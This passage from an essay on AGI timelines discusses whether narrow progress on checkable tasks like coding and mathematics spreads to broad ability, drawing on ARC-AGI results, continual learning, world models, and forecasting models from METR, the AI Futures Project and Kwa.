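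The earlier Microsoft study also provides weak evidence that skill transfers from checkable tasks to other tasks. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, correctly diagnosed 49.3 per cent of the hard cases, while the reasoning model o3 correctly diagnosed 78.6 per cent. Reasoning models owe much of their strength to reinforcement learning, particularly on mathematics and code. But o3 also incurred $7,850 in medical costs per case, compared with $2,745 for GPT-4o, so it had more information to work with. OpenAI may also have trained o3 on medical questions. To isolate the effect of training on checkable tasks, researchers need to train otherwise identical models on different tasks.

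### An experiment on transfer

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, did this with small open models. They trained copies of a model with about four billion connections on 5,000 prompts each, some on competition mathematics and others on ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from an automatic check of the answer or from a reward model that judged the whole response without seeing a correct answer.

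The table gives the percentage of problems solved in mathematics and coding. For open-ended requests, it gives the length-adjusted percentage of responses that a judging model preferred to a fixed competitor's.

| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
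| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Skill transferred easily among checkable tasks. Training on mathematics raised the coding score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also helped with open-ended requests, but only up to a point. More checkable data did not raise that limit. A similar model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many fields, scored just 30.3. Transfer from open-ended to checkable tasks was much stronger. The copy trained on chat solved mathematics problems almost as well as the copy trained on mathematics.

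This result fits a model in which C2 benefits from checkable training but soon needs another kind of information. Here that information was human preferences, which the reward model had learned from a large collection of ratings. Once people have supplied the ratings, a computer can mark any number of new responses, so a task that looks uncheckable can become roughly checkable, and the border between C1 and C2 can move. The approach is less promising for the shop adviser, because a shopkeeper may prefer confident advice to good advice, and the difference shows only in the accounts two years later.

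The experiment's results may not carry over to frontier models, which are far larger and usually get both kinds of training. The untrained model had little practice answering requests, so part of its rise from 4 to 30 may come from learning to give a usable reply. The requests were also short, whereas a skilled professional may work on one problem for weeks.

### Open-ended professional work

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs developed, tests AI on longer pieces of work. It has 240 real freelance projects, worth an average of $600 each, in fields such as architecture, video, animation and data analysis. People compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the score as the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

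Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best score on the index rose from 2.5 per cent at its launch in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 set the new record with nearly double the score of Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Better software around the models also contributed to the rise. Companies have released stronger models since July.

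No automatic check can determine whether a client would accept an animation, so a sixfold rise in nine months is hard to reconcile with the view that broad ability isn't improving. However, the index has no scores from before October 2025, so it can't show whether progress on this kind of work has sped up. The projects are also tidier than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that they are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job.

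A much larger study found that progress has been broad. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of how well models did over 6,000 tasks from a US government list of occupations. The ratings mostly showed AI improving gradually on nearly all kinds of task (a rising tide) rather than in sudden jumps on a few (crashing waves). On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 per cent in 2025.

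This counts against a sharp division between C1 and C2. But the study covers only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, which leaves out much of the work where slow feedback matters most. Broad progress can also be faster in some areas than others. A gain of ten points in about a year is modest compared with the growth in METR's time horizon, which increased several-fold over a similar period.

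Scientific research is open-ended work too, and its published output had changed little by the end of 2025. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, James Brand (2026) analysed papers posted to a large public archive. The number of AI papers had more than quadrupled in recent years, but other fields had sped up only slightly, and papers did not contain more theorems or figures than before. When AI agents reviewed 4,800 proofs, they found, if anything, more errors in the 2025 proofs than in earlier ones.

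Some of those errors were simple algebra mistakes that a language model could have caught, which suggests that many mathematicians were not yet using one to check their work. Slow adoption could therefore hide a large improvement in models' abilities. Brand also mentions researchers' limited attention and the time that physical experiments take. His data end before the mathematical results of 2026, which show how quickly a field's output can change once it has capable models and enough computing power.

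### How narrow progress could become broad

In the shop example, better algorithms stopped helping because the adviser had too few records to learn from. A training method that let the adviser learn ten times as much from each record would have the same effect as ten times as many records. With A at 1,000, it would raise the effective D from 100 to 1,000, and C2 from 91 to 500.

Cunningham and colleagues describe such a discovery as one way narrow progress could become broad. An AI system working only to raise benchmark scores might come across a far more sample-efficient algorithm, one that learns from fewer examples. The algorithm might even let a model keep adjusting its connections while in use, so that the shop adviser could learn from each client. A company could then go from having a narrow research tool to having a system that quickly learns unfamiliar jobs from one year to the next.

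Agents could search for better learning methods much as they search for faster kernels, because sample efficiency is checkable. A computer can give a learning program 1,000 examples of an unfamiliar puzzle and measure how well it does on new ones. Cunningham and colleagues also cite research arguing that most algorithmic progress has come from getting more out of the same data. Learning from few examples is possible, since a good business adviser has seen perhaps a few hundred shops.

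Cunningham and colleagues think agents may be good at raising benchmark scores but poor at making the major breakthroughs that efficient learning would require. Most benchmarks also do little to reward learning from few examples, since developers can let a system practise on similar problems as often as they like. A method that works on clean puzzles might also fail on noisy outcomes. If luck largely decides whether a shop succeeds, for example, even a good method can learn only a limited amount from a thousand records.

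The most direct evidence of a spillover would be a learning method that AI agents found through checkable tasks and that also worked in an unrelated field. For example, a model trained with such a method might learn to give good business advice from a tenth as many real outcomes as its predecessor needed. Researchers would have to hold the other data and the model's size fixed, or they could mistake the effect of more data or a larger model for that of a better method.

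Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence will come from comparing trends. If progress on checkable tasks improves general ability, scores on human-judged work such as the Remote Labor Index should start rising faster within a few months after progress in coding and mathematics speeds up, and maintainers should accept a growing share of the code changes that pass their tests. If AI research keeps accelerating through 2027 and neither happens, the case for a lasting gap between C1 and C2 will be much stronger.

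## Abilities that general intelligence may still require

The shop adviser needed a way to learn more from each record, and some researchers doubt that present methods will ever supply one. They think language models lack something people have, such as the ability to learn on the job, and that tuning will not add it. If they are right, AI tools could speed up most of AI research and hardly touch the hardest part of building AGI. With X standing for the missing ability, their argument has four premises:

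1. General intelligence needs X.
2. Present methods do not produce X.
3. X will not come from many small, measured improvements.
4. AI tools excel at small, measured improvements, so they will help little in finding X.

All four premises have to hold for the same X, and it is easy to change what X means partway through the argument. If X is "getting better at a job with practice, by any means", the first premise is nearly true by definition, but the second is doubtful, because a model that takes notes can improve a little. If X is "changing the connections in one's own network while working", the second premise is mostly true of today's models, but AGI might not need that ability.

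### Objections to the first three premises

One objection to the first premise is that AGI only has to match the results of human work, not its methods. Stockfish beats every human chess player by searching millions of positions, which no human does. Defenders of the premise can reply that methods like this may fail on unfamiliar work, which AGI also has to handle.

The second premise is hard to state precisely because "present methods" keep changing. ARC Prize (2025), a foundation that runs tests of general intelligence, considers reasoning models as important an invention as language models themselves. Someone who said in 2023 that the methods of the day could not solve unfamiliar puzzles may have been right, but that would tell us little about 2026. In a 2024 interview, which Afifi-Sabet recounts in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Chollet called language models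 a dead end and said OpenAI had set back AGI by five to ten years. A year later, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) made the narrower claim that large-scale pretraining had plateaued on true generalisation, which leaves room for reasoning models to succeed where pretraining alone did not.

The best evidence against the third premise is that GPT-3 gained an ability nobody designed when OpenAI made the model larger. OpenAI found in 2020 that GPT-3 could pick up a simple task from a few examples in its prompt, which smaller models did poorly. Defenders of the premise can answer that some better methods start out worse. Suppose the old method scores 80 and a new one scores 40 but would gain 10 points with each month of refinement. The new method would overtake the old one in the fifth month, but agents that keep only changes that beat the best score so far would already have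 discarded it.

How convincing these replies are depends on the ability, and researchers have proposed several.

### Learning from few examples

A child can often join a card game after watching two rounds, but AI systems have usually needed far more practice. AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 human games. At ten minutes a game, that is more than 18 years of continuous play. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models still generalise much worse than people do.

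Chollet has built a series of tests for this ability. In the first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal.

In spring 2025, leading language models scored zero on ARC-AGI-2 and the best reasoning models scored 1 or 2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. The winning entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition reached 24 per cent. In December 2026, the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Chen's system used open-source AI without internet access.

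Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. In May, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under standard conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. People had cited the near-zero scores as evidence that models could not handle anything new, but that argument is now out of date.

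I would not read the scores as showing that models learn as efficiently as people in general.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but a puzzle score measures only the last part of that learning. The 2025 winners trained on hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles to score 24 per cent. Specialised systems can also do well. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million connections, tiny by current standards, that trained only on ARC data. GPT-6 Astra's result means more because it is a general-purpose model, but ARC Prize does not consider it proof of AGI. According to Business Standard, this is because the games are closed and rule-bound in a way the real world is not. Pressing the same button in the same position always gives the same result in the games, while two identical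 shops can have very different years.

### Learning after training

Continual learning means getting better at a job by doing it. After six months, for example, a good human assistant knows which clients prefer a phone call and which reports nobody reads. A language model's connections normally stay fixed after training, so whatever it learns on a job has to fit in its context window, the text it can consider at one time.

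Patel argued in 2025 that the lack of continual learning was the main obstacle to AGI. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No notes would be good enough for the next student to play well at the first attempt. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told Patel that September that language models imitate people instead of learning from what happens when they act. He thinks continual learning needs a new design, which would also make a separate training phase unnecessary. LeCun, who now runs the start-up AMI Labs, lists the lack of a lasting memory among the limits of language models, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

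Developers could keep training a model while it works, but new training tends to overwrite old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sutton and colleagues trained standard networks on long sequences of tasks and found that the networks learned later tasks less and less well. Regularly resetting a few little-used units largely prevented this. Agents are good at finding small changes with measurable effects, such as this one, but this fix has not made on-the-job learning routine in large language models.

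The progress in 2026 came mainly from memory outside the network. In July, OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by turning on two settings (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available from move to move, and the other condensed long histories to fit in the context window. Later models show a similar effect.

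| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | With its earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best standard score, 81.2 per cent. Faisal also describes the method that won the competition's paper prize. It gives a model a complete record of what the model has seen and done, and lets the model search that record with code.

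These results count against the third premise. Around the end of 2024, the LessWrong post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* guessed that letting models create and revise their own notes would take a major breakthrough, but it mostly took engineering. The post guessed the same about continuous learning, such as an agent getting better at selling a product over 500 sales pitches. There is much less public evidence of progress on that ability.

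Notes also become harder to use as experience accumulates. Suppose an agent produces 50,000 tokens of work an hour and can consider a million at once. After a working year of 2,000 hours, it has produced 100 million tokens and can consider only 1% of them at a time. It can search the rest only if it knows what to search for, whereas an experienced salesperson often reacts to a customer's hesitation without recalling any particular earlier sale.

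In December 2025 Patel predicted that companies would release early forms of continual learning within a year but would need another five to ten years to reach human level. He expected steady refinement rather than a single solution. Patel, one of the best-known advocates of the view that AI lacks this ability, therefore accepts the first two premises and largely rejects the third.

### Staying reliable over long, open-ended work

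An architect can turn a vague brief into a workable building over a year, even as the budget and the client's wishes change. Gary Marcus doubts that current models can do such work. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the model a genuine advance but expects it to have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and to perform best where a computer can verify the result.

The length of a task alone no longer prevents AI from making progress. The LessWrong post described a slow scenario in which AI would struggle especially with problems that take people more than a few hours. OpenAI's agents have since worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, and Sumner's port of Bun took nearly two weeks, though both projects had automatic checks. According to Business Standard, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per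 cent on AutomationBench, which tests office workflows with many steps. On a test of operating a computer, it took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, and succeeded slightly more often.

A more intelligent model does not necessarily do more dependable work. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judges GPT-6.2 Astra smarter than earlier models but less useful in many ways. This is the opinion of one experienced user.

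Of these abilities, reliability may be the most open to gradual improvement, because an agent can make mistakes and still succeed if it catches them. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps, the agent gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and any uncaught mistake ruins the project. If the agent catches no mistakes, it almost never succeeds. If it catches 93 per cent, the chance of an uncaught mistake is 0.07 per cent per step, and it finishes about half of its projects. Raising the catch rate to 96.5 per cent halves the uncaught mistakes, so the agent can take on a 2,000-step project with the same chance of success. Developers can measure each gain and train for more.

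The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent could recognise them. Misunderstanding the client doesn't fit this assumption, because every later step can be correct and still serve the wrong goal. Trehan and Chopra's agents, which used older models, sometimes mistook a failed experiment for a success, and an agent that believes it has succeeded has no reason to look for a mistake. Errors that nobody discovers for months are also difficult to train against.

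### Learning from video and the physical world

LeCun's main candidate is an understanding of the physical world. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that the next breakthrough would not come from language models. 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he again compared AI with teenagers, who learn to drive quickly, and pointed out that nobody has built a Level 5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He thinks language models do well at programming and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences, whereas most information about the real world is much less predictable.

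Video is hard to predict. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is limited, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a street scene. A system that tries to predict every pixel also wastes computation on details that do not matter, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns a piece of video into a compact description, and another predicts the description of what is missing or comes next, so the system doesn't have to generate visual details such as individual leaves. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* describes the aim as capturing what matters in a scene. A robot with such a world model can predict the results of several possible actions and choose the best. In 2025 LeCun's former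 group at Meta trained a model of this type on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots using the model could pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in the training data. This is real progress, but it is still far from a household robot.

The comparison with teenagers is partly unfair. A sixteen-year-old taking a first driving lesson has already spent more than 80,000 waking hours watching things move and moving among them. People may need little practice because they already have so much relevant experience. If so, models mainly lack suitable data and a way to use it. Self-driving taxis also carry passengers in several American cities already, with nobody at the wheel, though only in areas their operators have prepared for.

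GPT-6 Astra also complicates LeCun's position. ARC Prize reports that while playing the ARC games, the model wrote the mechanics down as logical rules, invented its own shorthand for them and used the result to plan. A system built on a language model had therefore produced a world model. Marcus, who has argued for such explicit models for nearly a decade, feels vindicated but says the key question is how robust the ability is. A page of rules can describe a game with a few coloured blocks, but describing a cyclist on a wet road this way is much harder.

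### Trying unfamiliar methods with automated labour

Much of the work on a new approach is ordinary engineering, which counts against the fourth premise, that tools for making measured improvements are of little use in finding one. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a system for ARC puzzles that has no neural network and searches for short programs that explain the examples. Claude helped with the code and the research. The system solved 13.33 per cent of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53 per cent on the competition's leaderboard. Chen's result is far better, but the project shows that a language model can help people develop a method very unlike its own.

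Running more experiments also produces more lucky accidents. The researchers at Cognizant set out to train a network that would guide an evolutionary search by judging candidate answers. It worked less well than they had hoped, but to test it they needed a second model to produce candidates, and the second model became their 75-million-connection puzzle solver. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* includes such accidents in its fast scenario, where human creativity is still the bottleneck but AI tools let researchers run far more experiments.

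Deciding which unsuccessful approaches deserve more work is harder. For much of the 1990s and 2000s, other methods matched or beat neural networks on many tasks. LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks anyway, and in 2012 one from Hinton's group won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. But persistence often fails. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began entering common-sense knowledge by hand into a system called Cyc, which had not led to general intelligence by his death in 2023. In 1995 it would have been hard to tell from test scores which project had better prospects.

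Abundant labour can make up for some of this uncertainty. Suppose researchers have 1,000 unfamiliar ideas, one of which would produce X, but only after 50 rounds of refinement. Taking every idea through all 50 rounds requires 50,000 experiments. A team that runs 500 a year would need a century, while a company whose agents run 100 times as many could finish in a year without having to judge which ideas are promising.

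Judgement would reduce the number of experiments the search needs. If the company drops the worst-scoring 90 per cent of ideas after five rounds, it needs 5,000 experiments for the first stage and 4,500 for the second, or 19 per cent of the number needed to test every idea fully. This is worthwhile if the right idea has more than a 19 per cent chance of surviving the cut. A random choice would give it a 10 per cent chance, so early results need to be only slightly informative. But they may be worse than random if a good new method starts badly because nobody has spent years tuning it.

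The example also assumes that the right idea is on the list and that the company can afford the experiments. It could not afford them if each needed a near-frontier training run.

A good test makes X much easier to find, because researchers can then work towards it through measured improvements. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a reasoning model did well on it in late 2024. ARC-AGI-2 lasted less than two years, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months. According to Faisal, the foundation thinks frontier AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the invention gap, the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. So the fourth premise is strongest for abilities that nobody knows how to test.

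### A new approach or more of the present one

LeCun is the best-funded advocate of the view that AGI needs a new approach. His company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026, although Techniques de l'Ingénieur had noted that spring that his company was presenting world models more as a complement to them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued in 2025 that people invented language, mathematics and science with nobody to imitate, and that language models could not do the same. He expects AGI to come from a different, more brain-like algorithm, and to need surprisingly little further research once someone has found that algorithm.

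Patel used to ask why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not made a single discovery by connecting two facts. Models made such discoveries in mathematics in 2026. These results answer Byrnes's more demanding challenge less fully, because the models worked on questions that people had posed, with concepts that people had developed over centuries. Even so, the proofs included new arguments, and anyone who thinks models only imitate has to explain where those came from.

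The opposing view is that present methods will be enough if companies keep scaling and refining them. Pachocki's observation that new abilities kept appearing as pretraining loss fell and the rapid rise in ARC scores both support this view. Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of good data may not be a serious obstacle, because models can generate more by acting in simulations and the real world. But they consider it equally possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

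The two sides may also disagree about what counts as new. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Supporters of scaling often cite the essay in favour of language models, while Sutton objects that those models rely on vast amounts of human text. If a company produced a language model that learned continually from its own experience, each side could claim to have been right. How hard AGI is to build depends more on whether researchers can reach it from today's models through a series of steps that each bring some improvement.

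Based on evidence from 2026, existing methods are probably enough for solving unfamiliar puzzles and for working reliably on tasks with clear goals. The case that a new idea is needed is stronger for physical skill and for learning on the job from noisy results. But the evidence for that is mostly slow progress, and progress on ARC-AGI-3 also looked slow until a few months before models solved it.

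### Doing without a human ability

Human beings suggest which abilities general intelligence can do without. People blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else, so learning from video cannot be strictly necessary, though they do learn by touching things and moving around. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new long-term memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on intelligence tests but could not live independently. By this comparison, a system without continual learning could do very well on tests and still be unable to fill most jobs.

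An AI company has a substitute that Molaison lacked, which is to train the next version of a model on the experience of millions of copies. What one copy learns then reaches all the others, whereas a human expert has to teach each apprentice separately. This would work well for common jobs such as bookkeeping. It would work less well for the habits of a single firm, which may not want to share its records and has too few of them to affect a large model much. To follow those habits, the model would still depend on its notes.

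Such a system could match skilled people at most cognitive work without learning the way they do. The first premise would be false in that case, even if the second remained true. The system would adapt to a new profession only as fast as its developer released new versions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months apart, which is no longer than many people need to settle into a new job.

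## What forecasts assume about the remaining difficulty

Anyone who forecasts a date for AGI has to estimate when AI will automate AI research and how long AGI will take after that. Suppose two forecasters both expect automated research in 2028, but one expects AGI within months of that and the other expects it 15 years later. They disagree only about how much difficulty remains once the tools are excellent. Even a short gap can include a lot of work, because a year of research at ten times the old pace accomplishes what used to take ten years.

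OpenAI's plans treat an automated researcher and artificial general intelligence as separate milestones. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI says it has met the first goal with a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reports that the 2028 system would also set its own research questions. But Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, does not expect systems "as smart as people in all ways" by 2028, according to Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*.

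### METR's pilot study

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a survey that METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran in August 2025. They asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, generalists with outstanding forecasting records, about the growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Respondents estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the specialists and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

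The superforecasters and experts also gave forecasts on the assumption that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median probability that the pace would triple by 2029 rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5 per cent. METR concludes that seeing whether AI reaches this level of research ability would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. But both groups still thought a tripling was unlikely, so they were assuming that a lot of difficulty would remain. Most of the experts took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split.

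By METR's estimate, the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled by late 2026, although AI was far below the level specified in the study. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Some of the acceleration therefore came earlier than the superforecasters' answers suggested.

The pilot's question also uses a slower baseline than METR's inquiry at Anthropic, which measured from March 2024. At about that time, the best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR found a further 1.4-fold acceleration across all developers. Multiplying the two gives 2.7 times the pace of 2022 to 2024. The result is rough because the two estimates use different versions of the index and neither covers the years from 2018, but it still makes 8 per cent look too low. However, AI research tools explain little of the first acceleration,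 so the threefold forecast could come true mostly for other reasons.

Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more generally. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

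### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has the most detailed public model of these dates. Its first milestone is the automated coder, which arrives when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, which arrives when a company would rather have AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. The last milestone before superintelligence is AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project calls this AGI in its charts, though it is a stricter standard than matching skilled people.

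The AI Futures Project's model originally extrapolated METR's time horizon to predict when an automated coder would arrive. That left it open to Naam's objection, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that time horizons measured on benchmarks far exceed what agents manage in real work. In August 2026 the project added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI raises the productivity of their software engineers.

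A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, delays the date by only two years, to spring 2030. Both dates depend on growth continuing at the same rate up to the last and hardest coding tasks.

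In the forecast, once the automated coder arrives, better AI models improve research judgement, which in turn produces better AI models. The forecasting model treats capability as depending on a single number, effective compute, so it can't represent the possibility Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which narrow research ability improves much faster than broad ability. The project itself calls the idea of one number "increasingly fraught". Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, also notes that the model assumes data will improve in proportion to algorithms, so it doesn't allow for a shortage of data such as the records the adviser to shopkeepers would need. He guesses that modelling data separately would make the forecast dates slightly later.

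His colleague Brendan Halstead sets a maximum time between the automated coder and AGI. In each simulation, this maximum is equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or unlimited. In half of his simulations, AGI therefore has to arrive within five years of the automated coder, whatever the rest of the model implies. He sets the maximum because the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and producing chips. This is a reasonable correction, but it means the gap in his forecast is partly his own judgement.

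The project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo said that progress was "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027* and moved his forecast to around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April he had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because time horizons were growing faster. He was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, as he estimates, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

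The largest revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave AGI, by their stricter standard, a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. In many of the futures they consider, AGI follows automated research within months.

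Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to mean that AI now multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7, a faster acceleration than they had expected. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. They then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7, which put the median date for the superhuman researcher at February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Discarding simulations that do not fit the evidence is sound in principle, but the ones left here are few and extreme. If they reached 1.7 for the wrong reasons, they are a poor guide to what happens next, and Lifland and colleagues are still trying to find out why their model was wrong.

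### Kwa's eight parameters

Thomas Kwa wanted a model that was easier to understand. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and the one in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight. It makes software efficiency, S, grow each year by

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. People work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so with f at 0.9 each of those tasks gets ten times as much human labour. A further equation determines f:

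f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

Here E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v measures how readily better models turn into more automation. The share f approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it.

Much of what the forecast assumes about the remaining difficulty is in the value of v. Going from half the tasks to 99 per cent requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, based on educated guesses. He also assumes that in January 2026 efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. The table shows how long the required growth would take if that rate stayed constant.

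| 1/v | Growth needed to go from 50% to 99% | Time at 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,000-fold | 2.7 years |
| 2.5 | 100,000-fold | 4.5 years |
| 4.2 | 240-million-fold | 7.5 years |

The full model also assumes that automation speeds up research and that computing power grows more slowly after 2029. It assumes AI can do between a quarter and half of the work at the start. Its median date for 99 per cent automation is in 2032. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

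Later evidence favours an earlier date. In the model, uplift equals 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of the work AI can do, so Kwa's July estimate of 2.5 for Anthropic implies a share of 60 per cent there. If the share was 50 per cent in January, which is the top of his range, a middle value of v gives about 62 per cent by July. The July estimate is therefore near the fast end of what he had assumed, though it comes from only one company.

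Kwa's model covers only the automation of AI research. It does not include research judgement as a separate skill or estimate how long AGI would take after that automation, so someone could accept 2032 as the date for automated research and still expect AGI decades later.

### A deadline for the present approach

In *Import AI 455*, published in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement, and a 30 per cent chance for 2027. If this doesn't happen, it could count against present methods. Clark thinks AI research is mostly engineering but needs some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a major way.

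His evidence comes largely from tasks with checkable results. In one, Claude models made a small training program 2.9 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Agents did less well on PostTrainBench, a test of how much they can improve small language models through further training. They scored 25 to 28 per cent, while versions made by human developers scored 51 per cent.

Clark writes that if no such system appears by the end of 2028, the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that needs human invention to fix. That seems too strong. He himself puts the chance that none will appear by then at 40 per cent, and a shortage of chips or a deliberate slowdown could also be the cause. Even if one did appear, that would not settle whether AGI is still hard to build, since a model could train a successor that was better at research and little better at anything else.

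### The case for a long wait

Sceptics often dispute the speed of progress without giving a date. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with claims about speed and scale, and one can accept the first while doubting the rest.

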